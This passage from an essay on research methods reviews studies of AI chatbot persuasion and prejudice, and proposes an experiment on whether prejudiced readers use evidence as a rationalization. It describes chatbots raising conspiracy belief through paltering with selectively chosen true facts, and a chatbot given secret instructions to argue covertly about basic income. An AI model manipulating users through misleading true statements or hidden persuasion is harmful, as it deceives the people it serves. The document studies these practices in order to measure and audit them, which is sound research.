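Because even motivated readers need a respectable case, as Kunda found, weakening the evidence is more informative than removing it altogether. Consider two invented readers, one who weighs evidence and one who is looking for a pretext:

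| Evidence in the message | Shift in the reader who weighs evidence | Shift in the reader who wants a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Strong figures | +12 | +12 |
| Weak figures | +3 | +11 |
| No figures | 0 | +2 |

Prejudiced and unprejudiced readers respond alike to an argument with strong figures, and nearly alike to one with no figures. They differ when the figures are weak but sound respectable, because a weak figure gives the prejudiced reader enough of a pretext to agree. An inattentive reader might also respond to weak and strong figures in the same way, so this pattern alone does not prove prejudice.

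Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment also provides evidence on whether arguments make people feel free to express a view in public. People wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Claude and Grok, which had raised private belief by more than 20 points, each raised that share by about 9 percentage points, and both rises could be due to chance.

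This seems to go against the view that arguments give people permission to voice opinions they were suppressing. However, the participants were uncertain about their theories, so they may have had no suppressed opinion to voice. A private conversation with a chatbot also provides little social cover, whereas the tweets that Bursztyn and colleagues studied told an audience about the evidence.

### A selective case that is entirely true

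Even under the accuracy rule, the chatbot persuaded some people to believe in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, almost as much as the average conversation. In the third, they raised it by 5.1 points.

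A model can mislead with true statements by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or placing two facts side by side so that they imply something false. For example, "The hostel opened in March. Burglaries on Mill Street doubled in April" might be accurate even if burglaries rose from one to two and the police caught the culprit, who lived across town.

An accuracy rule would restrain a message against the hostel less than it restrained conspiracy theories. There is little true evidence that the moon landing was faked, but any building with forty residents will have some true complaints made about it. A chatbot could pick the worst of these for an audience that dislikes migrants, and the message would pass a fact-check and contain no false claim to correct.

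To test such a message, an experimenter has to add evidence instead of removing it. They could show readers the original message and then supply what it left out, such as the number of burglaries and the burglar's address. Readers who were persuaded by the burglaries should then return to their earlier opinion. If those who dislike migrants keep their new opinion while everyone else returns to their earlier one, that suggests the burglaries were not what persuaded them. But the experimenter has to decide what counts as the missing context, and one who sympathises with the hostel may choose it as selectively as the chatbot chose its facts.

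### Keeping the group but changing how people see it

An experimenter can also keep the group the same and change whether it seems to belong with the audience. Jeboda and colleagues did this in their experiment about Latin American immigrants. Their chatbot stressed a shared American identity, a dual identity (both American and Latin American) or cultural boundaries, while a control group talked about technology. The researchers gave all the chatbot's instructions the same length and structure, and told it to rely on arguments rather than emotional appeals.

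The shared and dual versions each reduced people's tendency to see immigrants as separate from Americans by about 0.3 standard deviations. The divisive version had almost no effect compared with the control (0.04 standard deviations).

Changing these categories had little effect on what people were prepared to do. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to give money or goods was 3.25 after the shared-identity conversation and 3.07 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, was 3.85 and 3.45 in the same two groups. That difference was statistically significant, but the overall test across all four groups was not. Participants could also leave an email address to hear from up to three organisations that help immigrants. On average, they signed up to hear from 0.30 organisations after the shared-identity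 conversation and 0.27 in the control group.

Even these results are uncertain, because the exclusions were uneven. The researchers left out participants who couldn't correctly say what the chatbot had talked about. Even after they relaxed their original rule, this removed about a third of the shared-identity condition but only 2% of the control group. The people who remained may have been more attentive or more sympathetic to the message, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

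The weak effect of the divisive conversation is encouraging, though it doesn't show that hostile appeals fail. The chatbot argued that the two groups had different values and would struggle to live together, but it did not try to make people hate immigrants. Its messages also invoked a shared American identity about as much as the other versions did. In addition, some participants may already have thought of immigrants as separate.

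### Imagining life as a refugee

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared facts with emotional methods more directly, in three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. One chatbot corrected misconceptions with facts. Another interviewed people about their own values without offering new facts, and a third encouraged them to think about what refugees feel. In the most elaborate version, participants played a refugee leaving home or arriving at a border and described what they thought and felt. The control group discussed cats and dogs.

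The table shows how many percentage points each conversation added to the change in the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Conversation | Support for helping refugees, Britain | Support for helping refugees, Kenya | Support for refugee policies, Britain | Support for refugee policies, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual corrections | 1.1* | 6.9 | 1.3* | 6.4 |
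| Interview | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.0* | 0.9* |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Role-play | 9.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

In Britain, role-play raised support for helping refugees far more than facts did. In Kenya, facts also raised support, and on policy they worked about as well as role-play. Although people became more willing to help, none of the conversations significantly changed their general view of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they considered them.

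The role-play also lasted twelve rounds, twice as long as the factual conversation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imagination from that of effort. Its effect on support for helping refugees in Britain remained when the researchers accounted for the time people spent. Another British sample answered the questions immediately and again two weeks later. The estimated effect of role-play on support for helping refugees was 7.7 points at first and 5.9 points later, but the later estimate was not statistically significant. The two-week estimate for policy, 9.6 points, was not significant either. These estimates are too imprecise to establish or rule out a lasting effect.

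### Talking to the other party

Hostility between political parties is a useful comparison because most of its prejudice is open. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which covers five studies with 3,960 people, reports that partisans on average considered three minutes of talking with a human opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about their own death. With an AI opponent, the figure was 5.1 minutes.

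In a study of 500 people from both parties, ten minutes with a chatbot that represented the other party raised warmth towards that party by 4.3 points out of 100. That study had no control group, but a later one randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk with a Republican chatbot, debate cats and dogs with another chatbot, or play Space Invaders. Afterwards, the three groups rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29, 17 and 17 respectively.

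The effect also appeared in a choice with consequences. After discussing immigration with the AI opponent for five minutes, 67% of participants chose to talk with a real member of the other party rather than think about death for three minutes, compared with 61% of the control group.

In a further study of 1,104 Democrats, the conversation immediately raised warmth towards Republicans by 9.8 points, but a week later the increase was only 1.0 point and not statistically significant. When the researchers combined this study with a follow-up to the Space Invaders experiment, they found a small lasting effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

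### Facts, warmth or identity

Information probably helped the partisans warm to the other party. Before the conversation, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products, and Republicans made a smaller mistake about Democrats. Both groups became more accurate, and the people whose beliefs improved most tended to warm most to the other party. The Republican chatbot expressed less support for such products than real Republicans did, but it was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses.

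The researchers also had a language model rate every conversation from 1 to 5. The chatbots that represented the other party scored 2.8 for contradicting stereotypes about it, and the control chatbots scored 1.3. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. The researchers take this as a sign that information mattered more than warmth. But the control chatbots debated cats and dogs, which gave them almost no opportunity to contradict a stereotype about Republicans, so the gap largely follows from the choice of topic. The ratings also can't show which difference between the conversations changed people's feelings.

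The evidence about refugees points the other way, at least in Britain, where imagining a refugee's experience worked much better than correcting mistakes. But the role-play may have supplied information, since someone who has never thought about a border crossing may learn what it involves by imagining one. In the identity experiment, people changed how they classified immigrants without becoming reliably more willing to help them.

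No single explanation fits all three studies. Facts might work best when people hold a specific mistaken belief, as Democrats did about Republicans, and less well when people already know the facts but care little about the people concerned. That would explain the British results, but none of the researchers tested it.

### The same test for kinder messages

A chatbot that made a town less hostile to migrants could also be exploiting prejudice, even if many people would welcome the result. A tester who checked only hostile messages for exploitation and treated friendly ones as education would mostly be measuring whether the tester agreed with a message.

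Some of the friendly messages would fail. The chatbot in the identity experiment was instructed to play down differences between immigrants and other Americans. Leaving out relevant differences is selective, just like leaving out the worse record of the hotel next door. Participants knew only that researchers were studying how people talk with chatbots, not that the chatbot was trying to change how they saw immigrants. If manipulation is hidden influence, this was manipulation, even though participants had consented to the study and the researchers explained it afterwards.

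Testers can check role-play by changing the character. Suppose one chatbot asks townspeople to imagine being a migrant the council is about to make homeless, and another asks them to imagine being a neighbour attacked by a resident. If the two chatbots move opinion 10 points in opposite directions, role-play can support either conclusion, depending on who chose the character. Neither result shows what the town should do.

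A serious objection to treating the two chatbots alike is that the townspeople don't start out neutral. If they already give the migrants' interests too little weight, imagining life as a migrant may bring them closer to a fair judgment, while imagining life as the victim may take them further away. El-Sayed and colleagues' category of process harm doesn't resolve this objection, because whether it applies depends on whether the emotional appeal weakens people's reasoning or helps them notice something they had neglected.

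The objection is a reason to judge the two messages differently after testing, but not to use different tests. A tester can check whether each message makes accurate claims, leaves out something important, or moves opinion further than the facts support. A message that reduces prejudice without relying on dislike doesn't exploit prejudice in the sense used here, but it might still manipulate people in another way, for example by using invented stories to make them feel guilty.

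Some friendly messages may rely on dislike of a different group. A chatbot could win Democrats' sympathy for the migrants by stressing that Republicans want them gone, or win Republicans' sympathy by describing them as refugees from a socialist government that Democrats once praised. Either message might reduce hostility to migrants while exploiting hostility between the parties. A group swap would reveal this reliance on party hostility if naming a different opponent made the effect disappear.

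### Changing who is speaking

An experimenter can also keep the argument the same and change the speaker's group. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated with a chatbot that the researchers introduced as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against each person's opinion on one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid.

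Opinions moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues also analysed what participants wrote, and found that participants argued back and conceded points about equally often whichever label they saw.

Before the conversation, people trusted the model labeled Chinese less than the one labeled American, rating it as less honest and well-meaning but no less competent. It still persuaded them just as much. People who were most defensive of their nation's standing changed their minds less, but they resisted both models equally.

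In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of partisan bias reduced persuasion, but it gave people a direct reason to discount what the chatbot said. A model's country of origin is weaker evidence of bias, especially on whether social media makes people stupid. On surveillance, though, a cautious American might reasonably wonder whether a Chinese company had an interest in the answer. Equal persuasion across countries of origin could therefore mean that people judged the arguments on their merits, or that they failed to consider who might be making them.

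The swap might have produced a different result for people who were hostile to China. Liu and colleagues measured defensiveness about one's own nation rather than dislike of another. Neither statement was about China or Chinese people, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to an argument against a group if the speaker belonged to it. Some townspeople might find the case against the hostel more convincing from a migrant than from a neighbour, because the migrant seems to have less to gain. Others might welcome the migrant's name on the argument because it protects them from looking prejudiced.

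## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers have mostly used separate studies to swap the group, change the evidence and compare audiences. An experiment that did all three could show whether dislike of a group persuades people by itself, or only when a message also gives them a reason. The illustrative design below takes its parts from published experiments, but its numbers are invented, and none of the studies described so far combined the parts this way.

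### Four messages, two kinds of reader

A few weeks before the experiment, researchers ask people how warmly they feel towards a long list of groups, including migrant workers and students. They then invite equal numbers of people who dislike migrant workers and people who don't. Each participant rates, from 0 to 100, their support for closing a hostel in a fictional town, then reads one message and rates their support again.

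Every message calls for the hostel to close. The experimenter randomly chooses whether a message describes the forty residents as migrant workers or students. The experimenter also chooses, separately and at random, whether it includes the hostel's cost and safety record or an equally long passage about the building's age and window style. The lengths have to match because some readers may take a long message as a sign of a strong case.

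The researchers write the four messages in advance instead of letting a chatbot improvise, so that both kinds of reader respond to the same messages. A live conversation would be more realistic, but a model may respond differently to people who complain about migrants.

A control group reads about something else. The table shows how many more points each kind of reader would move than similar people in the control group, under two explanations of the hostel message. The first is that the word "migrant" is enough to move prejudiced readers. The second is that these readers use the evidence to rationalize, adopting it as a reason because it supports what they already wanted.

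| Readers | Residents | Label works alone: evidence / no evidence | Evidence as rationalization: evidence / no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less prejudiced | Students | 6 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Less prejudiced | Migrants | 6 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Prejudiced | Students | 6 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Prejudiced | Migrants | 14 / 9 | 14 / 1 |

The explanations make different predictions for only one message, the one that names migrants and gives no evidence. It moves prejudiced readers 9 points if the label works alone and 1 point if they need a rationalization. Under both explanations, the message with evidence about migrants moves prejudiced readers 14 points, so that result can't distinguish them. Adding the student version doesn't help, because the gap between 14 and 6 is the same in both columns. Adding less prejudiced readers doesn't help either.

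The interactions express the same difference in a form that researchers can test:

| Comparison | Label works alone | Evidence as rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of evidence on prejudiced readers, migrant hostel | 14 − 9 = 5 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| Effect of evidence on prejudiced readers, student hostel | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Interaction of group and evidence, prejudiced readers | 5 − 5 = 0 | 13 − 5 = 8 |
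| Interaction of group and evidence, less prejudiced readers | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Difference between those two interactions | 0 | 8 |

The last row is a three-way interaction, which measures how much the combined effect of the group and the evidence depends on prejudice. Real results would probably fall between the columns. If the migrant message moved prejudiced readers 14 points with evidence and 5 without, the three-way interaction would be 4. Half of the extra 8 points would then come from the label by itself, and half would appear only when the message had both the label and the evidence.

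A gap between two audiences in the moderator test doesn't show which one is misjudging the evidence. The less prejudiced readers' responses help with this problem. If these readers were reluctant to believe anything bad about migrants, the evidence should move them less when the residents are migrants than when the residents are students, but in the table it moves them equally in both cases.

A ceiling on the scale could make the interaction look smaller than it is. A prejudiced reader who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, whatever the message contains. If many readers start that high, the scale will understate the effect of the strongest message more than the effects of the others. The researchers could reduce this problem by choosing a proposal that few people strongly support at the outset, such as closing the hostel within a month.

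The same design works for hostility between parties. The messages could say that the hostel's owner gives money to the Republicans, to the Democrats or to the local library, and the earlier survey could measure how much people dislike each party. Democrats and Republicans who dislike the other party would read the same set of messages, so the researchers could see whether one side needs a rationalization more than the other.

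### What readers think the evidence proves

The result that suggests rationalization, 14 points with evidence and 1 without, could also have another explanation. Prejudiced readers may sincerely believe that the same figures are stronger evidence about a migrant hostel than about a student hostel, for instance because they expect migrants to stay for years. That belief would make no difference without figures in the message, so it would produce the same 8-point interaction.

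The label-alone result has a similar weakness. Some readers may assume that any migrant hostel is expensive, and for them the word "migrant" is evidence, though perhaps bad evidence.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed how easily this happens. Calling a country "a democracy" in a made-up scenario changed people's beliefs about where in the world it was. Race can suggest party in the same way. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry*, discuss an experiment in which state legislators might have inferred a constituent's party from their race.

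Dafoe and colleagues found that stating the missing details in every version, such as how long the residents stay, evens out readers' beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. They also tried building a natural experiment into the story. The hostel messages could do this by all saying that an employer and a college also wanted the building and that the council drew lots. Readers would then have no reason to think the migrants had ended up in a worse building or a rougher street, but they could still hold different beliefs about the migrants themselves.

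Since no wording removes every such belief, the researchers also have to measure them. Before and after the message, they could ask participants what the hostel will cost the town over five years and how likely it is that the hostel has made its street more dangerous. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews methods for measuring beliefs and how people update them, and for dealing with participants who give the answer they think the researchers want.

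Two further questions would show how much weight readers give the safety record. Of 100 hostels that make their street more dangerous, how many would have a record like this one? Of 100 hostels that don't, how many would? Dividing the first answer by the second gives the reader's likelihood ratio. If prejudiced readers answer 60 and 20 for the student hostel, a ratio of 3, but 60 and 10 for the migrant hostel, a ratio of 6, they are treating the same record as stronger evidence against the migrant hostel.

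A post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, explains why researchers should measure this weight as well as changes of mind. People can keep a view after hearing evidence against it without being biased. They may accept that the evidence counts against their view but already have strong grounds for holding it, or they may have heard the evidence many times and give it no new weight.

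If readers' beliefs about the figures are the same for both hostels, those beliefs can't explain the extra 8 points. If they differ, the result is harder to interpret, because dislike may itself have caused the difference. A reader who wants the migrants gone might settle on a high estimate of the cost because it supports closure. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard studies of such reasoning often can't support conclusions about its causes. This is partly because people who believe something because they want to believe it respond to new information in much the same way as people whose belief comes from what they learned earlier.

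The researchers could learn more by changing the belief themselves, telling a random half of the readers in every condition what the hostel will cost over five years. If the extra 8 points shrank to 2 among those readers, most of the gap would have come from different estimates of the cost. The researchers could also take the figures from a real hostel, leave out its name, and pay readers a bonus for accurate estimates. The bonus would give readers who were only claiming to expect a huge cost a reason to report what they actually expected.

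### How many people it would take

Interactions need far larger samples than average effects do. The statistician Andrew Gelman set out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose that N people take part, that half of them read the message, and that opinions have a standard deviation of σ. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the average effect of the message, which statisticians call the main effect, it is

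2σ/√N

To estimate an interaction, the researchers split the sample again, for instance into prejudiced and less prejudiced readers, and subtract one group's effect from the other's. The estimate now combines the chance errors of four groups, each with a quarter of the people, and its standard error is

4σ/√N

So the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

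An experiment large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculated that the interaction estimates that did reach statistical significance would average more than three times the true value.

The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction, as Gelman explains in *"You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction," explained* (2023). If a message moves one group 25 points and another 15, the main effect is 20, the interaction is 10, and the factor is 16. If it moves them 30 and 10 points, the interaction is 20 and the factor is 4. If it moves one group 40 points and the other not at all, estimating the interaction takes no more people than estimating the main effect.

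The hostel experiment depends on a three-way interaction, which compares eight groups. By the same algebra, the interaction has a standard error of 8σ/√N. If changes in support have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need 3,136 people, not counting the control group, for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point interaction in the rationalization column. They would need 256 people for the same chance of detecting the evidence's average effect in that column, which is 7 points.

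Mixed results would take many more people to detect. If the true three-way interaction were 4 points, the researchers would need 12,544. With 3,136, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. That result would count strongly against the pure rationalization account but would not rule out the mixed one.

The earlier survey keeps these numbers down by letting the researchers invite equal numbers of each kind of reader. If only a fifth of the sample disliked migrants, the experiment would need 4,900 people instead of 3,136. Measuring opinion before the message as well as after it also helps. If final ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points while changes had one of 20, an experiment that measured only final ratings would need 7,056 people instead of 3,136. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental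 Survey Research Applications*, compared designs of this kind by running six classic political science experiments in three samples, with 13,163 participants in all, and concluded that repeated measurement is better for most survey experiments.

Researchers with too few participants can still report an interaction if they analyse the data loosely. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suspects that many published interactions appeared only after researchers had tried several ways of dividing their participants. It also describes the common mistake of claiming an interaction because an effect is statistically significant in one group but not in another. If the message moved prejudiced readers 7 points and other readers 5, only the first effect might be significant, but the 2-point gap could easily be chance. To avoid both problems, the researchers should publish their analysis plan in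 advance, including the warmth score that separates prejudiced readers from the rest.

### When to ask about prejudice

The earlier survey raises the question of when to ask about prejudice, on which Mendelberg disagreed with Huber and Lapinski. Questions asked before a message may affect how people respond to it, while the message may affect the answers people give afterwards.

d’Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025), in *Where to place sensitive questions?*, looked at how political scientists handle this. Of 19 articles in leading journals between 2010 and early 2018 that combined experiments with measures of racial prejudice, seven measured prejudice after the experiment, five measured it just before, and seven used a separate survey, often weeks apart.

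They then compared the three placements, using questions about Black Americans, Muslim Americans and women. Moving the questions didn't change how people answered them or the average result of the experiment. It did sometimes change how strongly the message's effect depended on prejudice, though rarely by enough to alter a study's conclusion. That is reassuring for most experiments, but less so for this one, which depends on that relationship.

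Other results are also mixed. Albertson and Jessee (2022) repeated an experiment in which people respond differently to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", and found little sign that the results depended on whether people answered questions about racial resentment before or after it. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, compared several sets of questions. They found that asking people beforehand whether they endorsed racial stereotypes biased the experimental results, but found no widespread bias from the other sets.

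For the hostel, this favours asking about warmth towards many groups, weeks ahead, over asking whether migrants are lazy or violent. The researchers could also randomly assign people to answer the questions before or after the message. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses that arrangement and shows how to calculate how far either kind of bias could have shifted an interaction. The calculation gives a range of possible values, which narrows only if the researchers make assumptions about how people react to the questions.

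### Simulated readers

Recruiting three thousand people costs more and takes longer than simulating them with a language model, but FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* rejects simulated participants on the grounds that they are unrealistic and can't reliably model people's beliefs. The persuader's side of a simulated conversation can also be misleading, as Akbulut and colleagues found when they counted Gemini's manipulative cues.

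Simulated readers would be especially unsuitable as participants in the hostel experiment. If a model playing a prejudiced townsperson moved 14 points with evidence and 1 point without it, the model might be reproducing the psychological theory that the experiment is meant to test. Simulated readers could still help prepare the materials, for example by flagging a supposedly neutral passage that hints at the hostel's cost.

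### The people who read the messages

Of the 3,136 participants, 392 would dislike migrants and read evidence against a migrant hostel. If the rationalization account is right, the evidence would give them a new excuse for their hostility. The researchers can limit the harm by using a fictitious town, where no real council will act on anyone's opinion, and by leaving out insults, which the design doesn't need. Some participants may be migrants themselves, and they should know beforehand that the study includes criticism of social groups, so that they can decline to take part.

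Informed consent is difficult because people who knew the exact purpose would answer more guardedly. Researchers can instead give a general warning, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* when they told people at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. The review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed that study exempt from full review, but its subject was an economic policy. A board might reasonably demand more when the messages could increase hostility to a group.

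After the experiment, the researchers should debrief everyone by explaining the study's real purpose and correcting anything misleading. They would say that the hostel doesn't exist and that other people read the same message about students. Costello and colleagues found that a similar correction more than reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted conspiracy theories.

A factual correction may do less for the readers who most need it, because someone who used the figures as an excuse may keep the harsher opinion of migrant hostels in general. The researchers should therefore test the debriefing on a small group first, measure feelings towards migrants again afterwards and a few weeks later, and abandon the full study if the hostility lasts.

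The debriefing also shouldn't tell any reader that prejudice moved them, because the experiment compares averages. A reader who moved 14 points might have had good reasons.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Everyone in the hostel experiment reads a message about the hostel because the researchers pay them to. Outside the experiment, people who use a chatbot to plan holidays or fix spreadsheets may never discuss a hostel with it. The study by Velez and colleagues shows how much this difference can matter.

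The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

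Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert arguments rarely came up. Five weeks into the experiment, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even with these changes, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention.

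The rarity of covert arguments doesn't explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one covert argument because of their assignment, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their opinions didn't change more.

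Timing may account for some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, but many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time they measured those. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though these people weren't a random selection. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but didn't run it, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In the study of AI and human persuaders by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of the AI's effect faded within ten months.

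Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had argued similarly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much and used it about as often.

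For the hostel, this means that a 14-point effect in the laboratory describes what happens once a prejudiced person reads the message, but few might ever read it. Only about 0.3% of conversations on the service concerned immigration. The covert group averaged about 65 conversations each, so at that rate five people would together have had about one conversation about immigration in eight weeks.

The people who did have one might not be typical. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a chatbot's users dislike migrants, and that 15% of those users discuss the hostel with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. The message moves the first group 14 points and the second 6, as in the experiment:

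| Setting | Average shift across everyone | Part due to the extra 8 points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, where everyone reads it | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Ordinary use | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50% |

The total effect is much smaller in ordinary use than in the laboratory, but a larger share of it comes from prejudice, because prejudiced people raise the subject more often. To apply the laboratory result, researchers would need to know who has these conversations as well as how many there are.

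Results on basic income may also be a poor guide to the effect of messages about groups. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. They expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a more polarised issue. But a chatbot needs a few sentences to argue for basic income and only one word to name a group. If the label alone persuades prejudiced readers, a chatbot could mention migrants in an answer about rents or hospital queues and leave those readers to draw the conclusion. If they also need a rationalization, the chatbot would have to supply one each time for the mention to have much effect.

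Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor could ask the chatbot about rents in a town with many migrants and in one with many students, and check whether it blames the residents more readily in one town than in the other. But if the chatbot made such remarks only to users who had already complained about migrants, an auditor with a new account would never see them. The auditor would need accounts with the same complaints in their past conversations.
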